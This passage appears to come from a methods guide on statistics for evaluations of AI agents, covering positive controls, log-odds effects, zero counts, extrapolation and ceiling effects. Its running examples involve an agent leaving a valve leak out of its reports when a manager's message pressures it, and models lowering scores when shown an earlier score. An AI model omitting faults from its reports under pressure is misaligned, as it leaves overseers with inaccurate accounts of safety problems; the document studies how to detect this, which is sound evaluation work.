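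As a **positive control**, the evaluator can add a much stronger cue to the unchanged scenario, such as the direct order from the operator that Reblitz-Richardson used. If the agent then omits the valve, the evaluator knows that the agent is able to do so and that the scoring detects it. If the agent still never omits the valve, the null result for the manager's message is harder to interpret, because a fault in the test could also explain it.

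A successful control doesn't show that the test can detect weak cues. Suppose the agent omits the valve in 0.1% of runs unprompted and in 50% when ordered to, a push of 6.9 in log-odds. A manager's message with a push of 1 would raise the rate only to 0.27%, and there would be a 44% chance of seeing no omissions in 300 runs. A series of controls, such as a hint, a polite request and an order, is more informative. The weakest one that produces a clear shift indicates how strong a cue must be for the test to detect it.

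The evaluator can also run a separate pair of conditions that adds the same known pressure to both versions. This moves the baseline towards the middle without changing the valve. The message's effect in that pair estimates its effect in the original scenario, provided the two pressures add up in log-odds. Järviniemi and colleagues assumed the same for their twelve factors. They checked only a few combinations, found no significant exceptions, and didn't investigate further.

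### Zero counts and the far end of the curve

Log-odds have no finite value when a count is zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If the agent omits a fault in 0 of 100 runs without the message and 5 of 100 with it, the observed shift is 5 percentage points in probability but infinite in log-odds.

A common correction is to add half an event to each count, so that 0 omissions and 100 reports become 0.5 and 100.5. This gives a push of about 2.4. With 0 and 50 omissions in two sets of 1,000 runs, the observed rates are the same, but the estimated push is 4.7. The estimate depends heavily on the number of runs, so it doesn't measure the cue's effect. It is better to publish the counts and the shift, with a lower limit for the push. In the larger test, a baseline of at most 0.3% and a rate with the message of at least 3.9% imply a push of roughly 2.6 or more.

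It is also risky to measure the shift where the baseline is uncertain and extend the fitted curve to the case that matters. On the leak ladder, the fitted log-odds of omission were 5.17 − 0.153 × leak, and the manager's message added 1.20. For a 100-litre leak, twice the largest on the ladder, this predicts an omission rate of 0.004% without the message and 0.013% with it.

Suppose the message also makes the agent obey without further thought in 1% of runs. On the ladder, this would add less than 1 percentage point on every rung, which is too small to detect with 100 runs per condition. At 100 litres, it would make the true rate about 1%, roughly 75 times the predicted rate. Ordinary mistakes could have a similar effect. An agent that loses track of one item in every 200 reports would omit the largest leak at least that often, even if the curve predicts a lower rate. Only runs of the 100-litre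 case can rule out such errors, and the evaluator can use the 3/n rule to calculate how many are needed.

### Testing whether a ceiling explains a pattern

A ceiling can also make added noise look like a shift in one direction. In the scoring study by Kapetanovic and colleagues, many texts scored close to the maximum of 5 without the note about an earlier score. If the note only made the models' scores more erratic, the scores for those texts could fall but hardly rise, and the average would drop. The researchers therefore tested whether the ceiling could explain the lower scores.

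The measure was the distance between 5 and a text's average score without the note, for each of the 160 combinations of model and text. If the ceiling were responsible, scores near 5 should fall most, and scores further away should fall little or not at all.

Before adjustment, the data gave some support for a ceiling effect. The change in score was 0.21 points less negative for each extra point of distance from 5 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.41). After the researchers adjusted for the model and the type of text, the estimate was 0.30, but its interval of −0.05 to 0.65 was compatible with no relationship. The calculation is also slightly biased towards finding a relationship, because the score without the note is used to calculate both the distance and the change. That bias should be small because each average is based on 400 attempted runs.

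The more direct check excluded scores near the ceiling. In 60 combinations of model and text, the average score without the note was at least 3.0 and below 4.5. The note lowered the score in 50 of them, by 0.23 points on average (interval 0.10 to 0.34). The average fall across all eight models and 20 texts was about 0.25, so excluding the highest scores made almost no difference. The ceiling may contribute to the pattern, but it can't fully explain it.

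An evaluator can apply the same check to a behavioural-shift test that already has results from many scenarios. If a manager's message seems only to reduce omissions, the evaluator can look at the scenarios where the baseline left room for an increase. If the message reduces omissions there too, a ceiling alone does not explain the pattern.

A ceiling may still explain another result in the scoring study. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 without the note, with a 92.6% probability of a score beginning with 5 and a 7.4% probability of one beginning with 4. With the note, the probability of a score beginning with 4 rose to practically 100%, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues interpret this as a threshold-like response, in which the model reacts to the presence of the note but hardly to the value of the earlier score.

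But a probability of 100% can't rise, so a lower earlier score could have had a stronger influence that didn't show. The first digit also doesn't distinguish between scores from 4.0 to 4.9. On a summarising task where the researchers looked at the full score, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.
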